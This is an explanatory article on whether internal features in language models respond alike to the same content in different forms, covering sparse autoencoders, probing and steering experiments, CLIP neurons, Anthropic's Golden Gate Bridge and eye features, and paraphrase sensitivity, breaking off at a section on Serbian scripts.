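# Feature invariance in language models: does one internal concept respond alike to a chart, a spreadsheet and an analyst's remarks?

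## What it means for a feature to be invariant

A feature is an internal signal in an artificial neural network that stands for some idea. It is invariant if its strength stays nearly the same when the idea appears in a different form. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, these forms can be as different as prose, program code, a table of numbers and a picture. Researchers look for invariant features as part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models between input and output. Invariance matters to anyone who gives a model the same facts in more than one form and expects the same answer.

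An invented company has revenue of 120, 118 and 97 million over three quarters. A manager could give a model these figures as a bar chart or as three spreadsheet cells, or she could just pass on an analyst's remark that "sales dropped sharply in the third quarter." On the surface, these inputs have almost nothing in common. The chart is a grid of coloured pixels, the cells are digits with separators between them, and the remark contains no figures. A feature inside the model that represents falling sales would be invariant across these inputs if it responded alike to all three.

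### From inputs to hidden states

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks, and the model replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates the list at every position, partly by drawing on the lists at earlier positions, so the list at the word "quarter" can hold information about a drop in sales mentioned a few words earlier. The list at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. In a large model, it contains thousands of unlabeled numbers.

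Spreadsheet cells are normally written out as text and processed the same way. Charts and other pictures require a vision-language model, which is a language model that also receives images. In the common design, a separate network called an image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and computes a list of numbers for each. Another small network converts these lists to the length that the language model uses, and they join the text tokens in the sequence. The same layers then process both. The company's chart may occupy hundreds of positions in the sequence, while the remark occupies fewer than a dozen.

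This arrangement does not guarantee that a model's representations of a short bar and the word "dropped" have anything in common. Training may make them similar, because charts often appear alongside sentences that describe them, but whether it has done so has to be measured in each model.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

A neuron is a single number in the network, and most neurons in a language model help represent many unrelated things at once, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*. Researchers therefore look for a shared signal in directions instead. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each number in the hidden state. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results measures how far the state points in that direction. A feature is a direction that becomes active when a particular concept or pattern is present. A hidden state has room for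 far more features than it has numbers, provided that the directions are nearly at right angles to one another and only a few are active at a time. This picture is a working hypothesis. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) based their whole method in *Scaling Monosemanticity* on it, but described it as not much tested.

Their method uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a few active features out of a large dictionary. It has two halves. The encoder computes how active each feature is. For a hidden state x, the activity of feature i is

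fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where wᵢ holds the weights, the dot stands for multiplying and adding up as above, and bᵢ is a bias, a constant that sets how large the sum must be before the feature responds at all. Negative results become zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the hidden state from the active features:

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Here dᵢ is the direction that feature i contributes and c is a constant. Training penalises both the squared distance between x and x̂ and the total activity of the features. The second penalty keeps most features inactive.

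Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the hidden states. The features may therefore miss up to 35 percent of the variance, so failing to find a feature for a concept is poor evidence that the model lacks that concept.

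An SAE learns its features without labels. People or another language model label each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Peng and colleagues therefore distinguish the feature, which is a number, from the concept, which is a description in ordinary language that may not fit the feature. A label such as "falling revenue" is a guess that still needs testing.

### Invariance, selectivity and equivariance

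Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, and an SAE had learned a feature with direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) and bias −0.5. The invented company's chart, cells and remark each produce a hidden state, as does a chart of rising revenue, which serves as the control.

| Input | Hidden state | Weighted sum | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart, revenue falls | (1, 1, 2) | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| Spreadsheet, revenue falls | (1.2, 0.9, −1) | 1.50 | 1.00 |
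| Remark, revenue falls | (0.9, 1.1, 0) | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Control, revenue rises | (0.2, 0.3, 2) | 0.34 | 0 |

For the chart, the calculation is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 + 0 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.90. For the control, the result is −0.16, which the encoder sets to zero.

A feature is invariant if its response stays nearly the same when the form of the input changes but its meaning does not. Most people would call a feature invariant if its responses to different forms of the same content ranged from 0.88 to 1.00, but whoever measures it has to choose how much variation to allow and defend that choice. Invariance is useful only if the feature is also selective, meaning that it stays inactive when its concept is absent. A feature that responded at 0.9 to every input would be perfectly invariant but would carry no information.

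Compared as wholes, the hidden states group by format and hardly at all by what happened to the revenue. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two states that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The falling chart and the spreadsheet have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, although they show the same figures, while the falling chart and the rising chart have a cosine similarity of about 0.90. The feature doesn't depend on format because it gives zero weight to the third number, which encodes the format: 2 for a chart, −1 for a spreadsheet and 0 for a remark.

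So states can share an invariant feature even when their overall similarity is low. Later layers receive the whole state, including the third number, so they can also read the format. A model may therefore answer differently when the same content comes in a different form, as models sometimes do.

Not every feature should be invariant to every change. If third-quarter revenue were 60 million instead of 97, a feature for "revenue fell sharply" should hardly change, while a feature for the size of the fall should increase to match. This second behaviour, in which the response changes in step with the input, is called equivariance. If T is a change to the input, invariance requires f(T(x)) = f(x), and equivariance requires f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)), where T′ is the matching change in the response. The distinction matters for the invented company because its three inputs carry different information.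 The chart and the cells show a fall of 21 million, about 18 percent, from the second quarter. The remark gives only the quarter, the direction and the word "sharply". A size-of-fall feature could therefore agree between the chart and the cells, but no feature can recover the 21 million from the remark. Researchers testing for invariance must first identify which part of the meaning the inputs share.

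Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, put invariance and selectivity into a single score. They worked with networks that process images, and they count a unit as firing when its response passes a threshold. They set that threshold separately for each unit so that it fires on about 1 percent of random inputs; this is its global firing rate, G. Then they take the inputs that activate the unit most strongly, make transformed versions of each, and record the share on which the unit still fires, the local firing rate L. The score is

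S = L / G

A unit that fires on everything has L = 1 and G = 1, so it scores 1. A unit that fires on 1 percent of random inputs and on every transformed version scores 100, the maximum. If the transformed versions were equal numbers of charts, spreadsheet cells and remarks, and this unit fired only on the charts, it would score 33. Goodfellow and colleagues tested simple one-layer networks on natural video, using neighbouring frames as the transformed versions. A network without constraints on its weights and activity averaged 25.88, and the best constrained network averaged 32.41.

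They suggest that the measure could work for virtually any kind of feature. When it is applied to revenue, its weakness is the denominator, G, because random inputs seldom concern revenue. A feature that responds to every mention of revenue, rising or falling, would therefore have a low G and a high score. Only near misses such as the rising chart would reveal the problem. Templeton and colleagues ran this sort of check on a feature for errors in code. It fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a Python program and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English.

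### Reading information out, and showing that the model uses it

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a piece of information from hidden states. A researcher collects states from many charts, spreadsheets and remarks, labels each with its format, and fits the classifier to the labels. In the three-number example, a rule about the third number would be right every time. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but not that the rest of the model uses it. The format could be perfectly predictable from the states at some layer without ever affecting an answer. Observing that a feature activates has the same limitation. Templeton and colleagues say explicitly that their tests with buggy programs showed only that the feature activates in response to bugs.

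Researchers need an intervention to establish that a model uses a feature. They change a hidden state and see whether the output changes. They can push a feature up or down (steering), remove it (ablation), or copy in a state from a run on a different input (patching). In the example, subtracting 0.9 times the feature's direction from the chart's state leaves (0.28, 0.46, 2). The feature's value is now zero, and the third number is unchanged. If the model then stops reporting a fall in revenue, the feature contributed to the answer. If the answer stays the same, the model can produce it without the feature.

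Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a small program that multiplies two numbers and asked for its output on 1 and 2. Claude normally answered 2. When they held a feature for addition at five times its maximum observed value, it answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. This is good evidence that the feature can control the output, but weaker evidence about ordinary operation, because five times the observed maximum is far outside the model's normal range. Stronger evidence about ordinary operation comes from code that did involve addition. When Claude worked through it, the researchers estimated that the feature was among the ten with the most influence on the output.

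SAE features are not necessarily the best tool for either job. Peng and colleagues review an evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a tweet is happy. Classifiers using SAE features did no better than classifiers using the original hidden states. Peng and colleagues' explanation is that a reconstruction cannot contain more information than its original. A company that already knows it wants to detect falling revenue might do as well or better with a probe. An SAE adds the chance of finding a concept that nobody thought to look for.

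### Concept cells, CLIP and the Golden Gate Bridge

The idea that one unit represents one concept became prominent in neuroscience. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a deep brain region important for memory. A university release, *Single-Cell Recognition Research Finds a Halle Berry Neuron* (2005), describes the most famous case, a neuron that responded to pictures of the actress, including some of her in the lead role of *Catwoman*, and to the letters of her name. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a later experiment that added sound, in which one neuron responded to pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her name, both written and spoken.

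These cells, now known as concept cells, are less selective and less invariant than their nicknames suggest. The Winfrey neuron also responded, more weakly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" did not respond when Aniston stood next to Brad Pitt, a failure of invariance, and it did respond to her co-star Lisa Kudrow alone, a failure of selectivity. Full invariance is also uncommon. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) found 314 units (single neurons or small clusters) that responded to exactly one of the pictures they showed. Only 86 of these, about 27 percent, also responded to the written name.

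*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported a similar pattern in CLIP, an artificial network that OpenAI had trained on images paired with text. OpenAI described a "Spider-Man" neuron that responds to images of a spider, to the comic-book character in costume or drawn, and to the word "spider". The neuron received the word as an image, so this tests invariance across styles of image more than between images and text.

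CLIP also has a finance neuron, which shows the problems that loose selectivity can cause. It responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and the researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by making the neuron fire. They found no neuron for San Francisco, although CLIP could often recognise photographs taken there. They suspected that CLIP might represent the city as a direction spread over many neurons. Researchers later used SAEs to look for such directions.

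CLIP's features also do not all respond equally to images and text. In *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) scored each feature by how much of its activity came from images and how much from text. Some features leaned strongly towards images, such as one for objects that are partly ocean blue, and others leaned towards text, such as one for strong emotion. They put most features in a shared middle group, but they defined that group as everything within one standard deviation of the average, a range that would include most features in almost any data.

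The best-known feature in a language model is the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In every language, this feature had the highest average activity. It also responded to images of the bridge, even though the SAE had trained only on text. The SAE could not have learned to link the bridge's name to its appearance, so the link must come from Claude. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its maximum activity, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

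How selective the feature is depends on how strong an activation must be to count. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activations fitted the label, and the strong ones fitted well. Weak activations included other San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the feature's activations have nothing to do with the bridge, and that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. These claims can both be true if the weak activations greatly outnumber the strong ones. Testing invariance also means checking whether the feature responds every time its concept appears. For this, Templeton and colleagues had only the Wikipedia sentences and some sample images, and they call the generalisation to images a very preliminary observation. Anthropic adds in its own summary that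 knowing a model's representations does not reveal how the model uses them.

A bridge is also an easier case than a bad quarter, because either its name or its familiar outline is enough to identify it. The figure of 97 million is a fall only because the figure before it was 118 million, so a feature for falling revenue has to depend on a comparison of two bar heights in the chart or two numbers in the spreadsheet. A model cannot make that comparison in its first step. Templeton and colleagues took their hidden states from halfway through Claude because they expected to find abstract features there, after the earlier layers had processed the input. Even a feature for an eye needs layers of simpler patterns beneath it to respond to both a drawing and a sentence.

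## How layers build concepts from simple patterns: the eye feature in drawings and prose

Before a model can represent an eye or a bad quarter, it has to put together the words it received. When a word is split into several tokens, the model's early layers join them, a process researchers call detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to 2022 work by Elhage and colleagues, and describes a later finding that early layers combine the separate tokens of a name such as "Beats Music" into one representation.

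Every layer does this with two kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the state at each position separately. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examines both in twelve models on English text. In layer 1, a few attention heads carry a weak signal from the preceding token to the last piece of a word, and the MLP combines that signal with the piece already there. Most of the joining happens in the first 6 to 30 percent of the layers. A single direction in these early states predicts whether the pieces will be joined by the final layer. On natural text it scores 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

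### Counting characters and finding table cells

Early layers track layout as well as words. Emails, source code and scanned articles often have lines of a fixed width, and a model that continues such a text has to know when to start a new line. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, does this (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, 2025). When the Gettysburg Address is wrapped at 40 characters, its third line is "a new nation, conceived in Liberty, and". That line has 39 characters, so the next word, "dedicated", does not fit. A person can see this, but the model receives only tokens, without character counts.

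In the first two layers, the researchers found ten features that respond to the number of characters since the last line break. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. About a third of the way through the model, other features become active when the count approaches the width of the earlier lines, whatever the next word is. Later features combine the remaining space with the length of the word that Claude is about to write, and activate only if the word will not fit. When the researchers replaced the part of the early states that holds the count with its average value for a different count, Claude changed its prediction about the line break.

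The counting features are equivariant, so their responses change to match when someone rewraps a paragraph at a different width. Two copies of the same earnings summary, one from an email with short lines and one from a report with long lines, will therefore produce different early states at many of the same words. The model needs this information about line width to continue either document, but these differences make the first few layers a poor place to look for a feature that ignores form.

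Errors in tracking layout can also change a model's output. Gurnee and colleagues inserted the characters "@@", which mark the start of a new block in listings of code changes, into a text without changing the length of its lines. Some of the attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break now also attended to the "@@", and this disrupted a line break that Claude had previously predicted with a probability of 0.79. The researchers then tried 180 different pairs of characters. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the most likely continuation. The few that caused serious disruption mostly came from code or served as separators. One was a pair of vertical bars, a character that also separates the cells in plain-text tables written in Markdown. The experiment shows that a mark irrelevant to the content can affect the output by causing a miscount early in the computation.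 It tested only line lengths, so it does not show that a stray bar would change an answer about revenue.

Early layers also have features specific to tables. Using 20 synthetic Markdown tables, Gurnee and colleagues found some features that respond to the vertical bar in a particular row and others that respond to it in a particular column. A model needs features like these to connect the invented company's 97 million with the heading "third quarter" rather than the neighboring quarter.

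Such features are easy to mislabel. The research group T-Tech repeated the line-breaking analysis on openly available models. They report in *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* that SAE features there also encode position, but that automatically generated labels often miss what the features do. Gurnee and colleagues, working without automatic labels, saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks and could tell them apart only by testing them on text with controlled line widths.

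### A shared space in the middle layers

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposes that language models process text in four stages, beginning with detokenization, partly because attention heads in early layers attend mostly to nearby tokens. The stages overlap, and some tokens may be processed differently from others, so "early", "middle" and "late" are rough descriptions.

A model would have to bring different forms of the same content together in its middle layers. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that it does so in a shared space, which they compare to a region of the human brain thought to integrate information from sight, hearing and other senses. Inputs with similar meanings should have similar hidden states there, whatever their form. To test this, they compared English with Chinese, and ordinary language with arithmetic, code, images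 and sound.

Because unrelated inputs can also have similar hidden states, Wu and colleagues used a relative test. Let a be an input in one form, b the same content in another form, and c unrelated content in the same form as b. The hypothesis requires

sim(a, b) > sim(a, c)

where sim is the cosine similarity of the hidden states at a given layer. For a photograph of a dog, its own caption should be closer than a caption about a train. Because b and c are both captions, a general resemblance between photographs and captions cannot produce the difference.

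For 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, similarity peaked above 0.8, and the gap between matching and non-matching pairs was large only in the middle layers. With 1,000 photographs and their captions, Wu and colleagues found a much smaller gap in two vision-language models, LLaVA and Chameleon. It reached about 0.04, compared with about 0.25 for the translations. Some of this difference is expected, because a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Even so, the averages are not evidence that a picture and a sentence end up with nearly the same hidden state.

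Wu and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the middle layers contain. A language model's last step turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the logit lens applies that step to an earlier state. In the middle layers of Llama-2, which was trained mostly on English, the state at the comma in a Python list such as `[1.0, 2.0,` was often close to the word "and", which is how a list might continue in English. In the last layers, the state moved towards the token that came next in the program. Similarly, for most of the 540 function arguments tested, the state in the early and middle layers was closer to the name of the argument's role, such as "end", and the state in the last layers was closer to the number or expression the program required. Late layers therefore have to restore much of the form that an invariant feature leaves out, because the output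 has to be valid Python or grammatical Chinese.

None of this shows that the models use the shared space. To test this, Wu and colleagues changed hidden states with vectors taken from English words and looked at how that affected the models' processing of inputs in other forms.

| Input | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 159 Python calls such as range(5) | Add the vector for "start" and subtract the one for "end" | Up to 67 percent became calls with an explicit start, such as range(0, 5) |
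| Image with two colours | Replace the states for one colour, using the word for a third colour | At the best layer, the model named the new colour and the unchanged one in over 80 percent of cases |
| Animal sounds | Add the word for another animal and subtract the original | The probability of "mammal" moved in the intended direction, but stayed between about 0.55 and 0.75 |
| Spanish text | Add "Good" and subtract "Bad" | Average sentiment of the continuation rose from 0.143 to 0.159 |
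| Chinese text | Add "Good" and subtract "Bad" | Average sentiment rose from 0.178 to 0.179 |

The Python result is the most convincing, because a pair of English words was enough to switch the model from one call to another that does the same thing. The colour experiment has a good control, since a model that merely repeated the inserted word would have got the unchanged colour wrong. But the intervention was drastic, because the researchers held the replaced states fixed through all the remaining layers. The sentiment results are weak. Wu and colleagues call steering across languages consistently successful, yet the increases in the table are smaller than the variation between repeated runs (standard deviation roughly 0.03).

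### Where abstract content sits

Later work at Anthropic located the boundaries between layers more precisely. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) applies the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, mostly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in the hidden state that makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later in the text. It averages over 1,000 prompts, so each direction reflects a general tendency to mention an idea rather than a quirk of one passage.

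The lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. From about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the model, it gives words for ideas that persist across tokens, and in the last few layers it gives the next token. In one experiment, the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting hanging crookedly on a wall. Partway through the word "crookedly", the middle layers contained "orange", and the final layers contained the rest of "crookedly".

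The noise in the early layers might only mean that the lens works badly there. Another experiment avoids this problem by measuring hidden states without the lens. The researchers blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, a blend with slightly more of one country gave a hidden state slightly closer to that country. From about 38 percent of the depth onwards, the state was close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed. An input's interpretation therefore appears to settle at around the depth where abstract content becomes readable.

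This content, the part of the hidden state that the lens can describe, never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance. In one set of tests, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. The researchers took the vector for a different item, split it into the part the lens could describe and the remainder, and swapped in one or the other. Swapping in the lens part, which held only 6 or 7 percent of the vector's variance, put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder.

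The lens is limited to ideas that correspond to a single token, and "falling revenue" is at least two. Its readout also depends on the task. When the researchers asked Claude to continue a passage set in the past, "past" did not appear in the readout. It did appear when they asked when the events in the same passage took place, although Claude used the right tense both times. Anyone comparing a chart with a spreadsheet therefore has to ask the same question about both, or a difference between the readouts may come from the question rather than the format.

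### Where images meet language features

Images enter the model differently from text. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) built a vision-language model to see at what depth image representations begin to activate language features. They connected CLIP's image encoder to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model from Google, with a single linear map, and trained only that map. They left the text-only Gemma model unchanged, so the map had to convert image representations into ones Gemma could already use.

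This design let the researchers use SAEs that others had trained on Gemma's text. At each of Gemma's 26 layers, they measured three things: how accurately the SAE rebuilt the states at image positions, how many features it needed, and whether its strongest features related to the picture. For the last measure, they discarded features that respond to almost anything, took the three most active remaining features for each of 1,000 images, and asked GPT-4o whether any of those features' descriptions matched something in the image. All three measures converged around layer 18, about 70 percent of the way through the model. Before that, the SAEs rebuilt the image states poorly, and their features' descriptions seldom matched the picture.

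In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found that pictures are connected with language before the late layers of a model. They collected hidden states from about 3 million image captions at several layers of a language model and compared each image position with all of these states. A patch showing a tall building might match the word "stories" in a phrase about a building with many stories. Averaged over 15 vision-language models and all the layers they examined, 68 percent of image positions had a fitting description among their five closest matches, compared with 24 percent using the logit lens.

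The two results are compatible if image states resemble text states from later layers. Krojer and colleagues found that image positions at the input and in the early layers most resemble text from the middle layers, around layers 8 to 16. Venhoff and colleagues compared image states at each layer only with an SAE trained on text at that same layer. An image state at layer 2 that looks like text at layer 10 would fit the layer-2 SAE badly, even if it already had a clear meaning. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the studies used mostly different models. If it is correct, Venhoff and colleagues found the depth at which image states match text states from the same layer, not the depth at which image states first acquire meaning.

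Both studies used fairly lenient tests. Krojer and colleagues counted a description as fitting if it named something elsewhere in the image, and Venhoff and colleagues needed one good match out of three. The model with the frozen Gemma was also weak. It answered 39.6 percent of questions correctly on GQA, a test of reasoning about images, while LLaVA-1.5, whose language model also learned from images, answered 62 percent correctly. Training the language model on images could move the point of alignment. A match with "stories" or "clocks" shows that the model represents an object in a photograph, but a match with "bar" would not distinguish the invented company's chart from the rising chart, which also has bars.

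### One feature for eyes in drawings and prose

Anthropic's eye feature is the clearest example of how a middle layer can respond to one idea in very different forms. Anthropic's October 2025 *Circuits Updates*, a collection of short research notes, describes how the feature responds to eyes in prose and in two kinds of drawing made out of text. ASCII art arranges keyboard characters on successive lines to form a picture. SVG is code that lists shapes with their positions, sizes and colours, which a browser then draws.

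The researchers had Claude produce smiley faces in ASCII and SVG, removed all comments and descriptions from the code, and examined the features in a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. One feature was active on the eyes in both faces and on prose about eyes in several languages. An eye was the character "@" in the ASCII face and a line of code for a small circle in the SVG face. Neither face contained the word "eye", so the feature cannot depend on a shared token or on any of the surface patterns that early layers detect.

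The eye feature responds to "@" or a circle only when other parts of a head come first. The researchers tested this by removing the rest of the drawing piece by piece. In ASCII, the feature needed only the top two lines of the head, which contained an underscore, two slashes for the forehead and then the two "@" signs. An "@" without these lines did not activate it. In SVG, a circle for the outline of the face had to come first. In a second test, the researchers kept the whole face but moved the eyes ahead of the rest, and the feature stopped responding.

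The second result follows from the first. In a language model like Claude, the hidden state at each position can draw on earlier positions but never on later ones, so when the eye comes at the top of the file, the model has the same information at that point as if the file contained nothing else. Since a lone circle does not activate the feature, a circle followed by the whole face cannot activate it either. Moving the eyes also changes the picture. Software paints SVG shapes in the order of the code, so a yellow face listed after the eyes would cover them, and in ASCII art, moving the eyes to an earlier line puts them above the head. Because the rearranged drawing no longer shows the same face, this was a poor test of invariance, though a good test of context.

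A better test of invariance used a dog that a person had drawn in SVG. The researchers examined it with features from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model before its training as an assistant. The code listed the nose before the eyes, and no nose feature responded until the researchers moved the nose after the eyes. Unless the nose overlaps the eyes, both versions produce the same picture, so the feature was not invariant to a change that a viewer could not see.

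It is less clear how well the features withstand other changes. Anthropic describes them as quite resilient to changes in colour and radius, but also says that the eye feature's activity is sensitive to the colour of the circles, the dimensions of the image and the number of characters in each ASCII line. It gives no figures for the size of either effect. Both statements could be true if the feature varies in strength but seldom disappears.

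### A collar mistaken for a mouth

The same dependence on context produces false positives. In Claude's drawing of a dog, the feature for mouths and lips was most active on one of the mouth's curves, which came soon after the eyes in the code. It also responded slightly at the start of the tail's curve and then stopped. When the researchers moved the mouth and tail away from the eyes, the feature was most active on the dog's collar, a rounded red rectangle, and remained active on the bell attached to it.

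The collar is red, rounded and wide, and in another drawing it could well be a mouth. It was also close to the eyes in both the code and the picture. The researchers do not know whether its appearance or its position mattered more. They compare mistaking the collar for a mouth to pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces in clouds. Eye features also responded mistakenly to the dog's ears and nose as possible eyes.

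These failures of selectivity suggest that the feature represents something closer to "probably a mouth, given what has come before". A feature for falling revenue might fail in the same way. If a report usually lists revenue first but one month lists headcount there instead, a fall in headcount could activate the feature. A test that used only correctly labelled tables in their usual order would not reveal this error.

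### Turning a smile into a frown

The experiments so far show that features respond to parts of drawings. To test whether features can also control what a model draws, Anthropic gave the Sonnet 4.5 base model the code for a simple smiley and asked for another in a similar style. Without steering, the model produced nearly the same face, with the smile a little lower.

In the original code, the mouth is a curve that starts at a height of 60, bends towards a point at 80 and ends at 60. SVG measures height downwards from the top, so the middle of the mouth is lower than its ends and the face smiles. Changing only the 80 to 60 would make the mouth straight, and changing it to 40 would turn the smile into a frown.

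The researchers steered the model with a feature they had found from its activity on ordinary sentences about smiling. It is what they call a motor feature, which makes a particular word more likely to come next, in this case "smile". When they pushed it down, the model drew a frown. At half the strength, it drew a straight mouth. Pushing it down also turned the smile in the ASCII face into a frown, although the model draws that mouth with keyboard characters rather than coordinates. Other features found in plain text added wrinkles, or a cat's ears, whiskers and muzzle, while keeping the original's bold colours and round shapes.

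The steering result is stronger evidence than the activations, because a feature identified in prose changed drawings in two formats in line with its label. The gradual change from smile to frown also makes it unlikely that steering just disrupted the model. But the steering did not use the eye feature. Motor features worked better than perceptual features, which respond to what is in the input, and the researchers note that a feature may respond to a smile without containing what the model needs to draw one. So the experiments do not show that Claude relies on the eye feature when it interprets a face. Testing that would require removing the feature and then asking the model what the drawing depicts.

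Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The researchers chose the examples, which are a handful of faces, a couple of dogs and a pelican on a bicycle. They do not report how often the eye feature responds when an eye is present, or how often it responds to something else, so readers cannot calculate a score for invariance or selectivity. Nearly all the concepts are concrete things with a typical shape. The researchers leave open whether similar features exist for more abstract qualities, such as artistic style.

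They also do not explain how the feature becomes active. For line breaking, Gurnee and colleagues traced the calculation from the lengths of individual tokens to the final decision. No one has done the same for the eye feature, so it is unclear how Claude gets from a few coordinates to a face, or whether it forms anything like an internal picture.

The drawings were also text, so the model read them without an image encoder. With a photograph, an encoder such as CLIP's lets every patch use information from every other patch before the language model receives any of them, so the patch with the eye can already contain information about the whole face. The order effects in SVG might therefore be weaker or absent with real images, but these experiments cannot show whether they are.

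### Why the order of the input matters

A small black circle can be an eye, a wheel, a button or a full stop. One feature can pick out the eyes because earlier layers have already combined each circle with its surroundings. The feature therefore depends on which surroundings the model has received so far.

Tables of figures have the same problem. If the invented company lists its quarters from earliest to latest, a feature for falling revenue could become active at 97, because 118 comes before it. Some companies put the latest quarter first. Then 97 has no figure before it to compare it with, and the feature could not become active until 118. Both tables contain the same facts, but a researcher looking only at the hidden state for 97 would find the feature in only one of them.

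The model could still have detected the fall. If the manager's question comes after the table, the hidden states at the question can draw on all three figures in either order. A feature that is inactive at the cell could still be active at the question, in time to affect the answer.

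## The same meaning in other words, scripts and languages

The invented company's analyst could have said "Q3 revenue fell steeply" instead of "sales dropped sharply in the third quarter." The two remarks share no words, yet a feature for falling revenue ought to respond to both. Rewording seems to be the mildest way to change a text's form. Switching to another alphabet replaces every token but keeps the wording, and translation replaces the words, the grammar and sometimes the alphabet.

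### Features that miss similar texts

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Those texts cannot show what the feature misses, because the feature fired on all of them. If the top twenty texts were all remarks about falling revenue, the label "falling revenue" would look right even if the feature did not fire on half of all such remarks.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this gap. A feature's sensitivity is the probability that it activates on texts similar to those that already activate it. Their test has four steps:

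1. Collect 15 short excerpts that activate the feature.
2. Give them to GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating words marked, and ask for ten new texts that share whatever the excerpts have in common.
3. Run the new texts through the model and the SAE.
4. Calculate the share on which the feature fires.

The researchers left the feature's label out of the instructions because labels are often too general, and a text written to fit a bad label would make a good feature look insensitive.

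They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But of 1,347 features that an automated test had rated as highly interpretable, 82 (about 6 percent) fired on no more than half of the new texts they should have fired on, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. Annotators who did not know where each text came from judged 79 percent of the missed texts indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, compared with 83 percent of genuine examples, so flaws in the new texts do not explain the misses.

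The true failure rate could be higher, because Tian and colleagues tested only the 2,061 of their 10,000 sampled features that occur fairly often and still fire on excerpts cut to about 21 tokens. This selection probably excluded features that need a long context, as one for falling revenue in a large table might.

One known cause of missed texts is feature absorption. An SAE's training penalises activity, which favours representing an input with one specific feature instead of a general and a specific one together. A feature for mathematics may then fail to activate on algebra because a feature for algebra activates instead. Similarly, a feature for falling revenue could fail to activate on remarks about falling third-quarter sales. Larger SAEs have room for more of these specific features, which may partly explain why sensitivity drops as SAEs grow. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94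 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million.

Another cause is a fixed limit on how many features can be active at once, which some SAEs use instead of a penalty. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) lists sentences where a feature took the last available place, at rank 128, and lost it when the sentence was reworded. For a sentence about ad blockers, the feature fell only to rank 134, but the SAE still set its activity to zero. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens, but they do show that a small change in the hidden state can switch a feature off completely.

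Both causes lie in the SAE, not in the language model, so a missed paraphrase is weak evidence that the model missed its meaning.

### Serbian in two alphabets

Paraphrases rarely mean exactly the same thing, so any difference in the features might reflect a difference in meaning. Serbian avoids this problem because its speakers use both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A fixed rule converts one into the other without changing the meaning, but the model receives entirely different tokens. For example, the word for revenue is "prihod" in Latin script and "приход" in Cyrillic.

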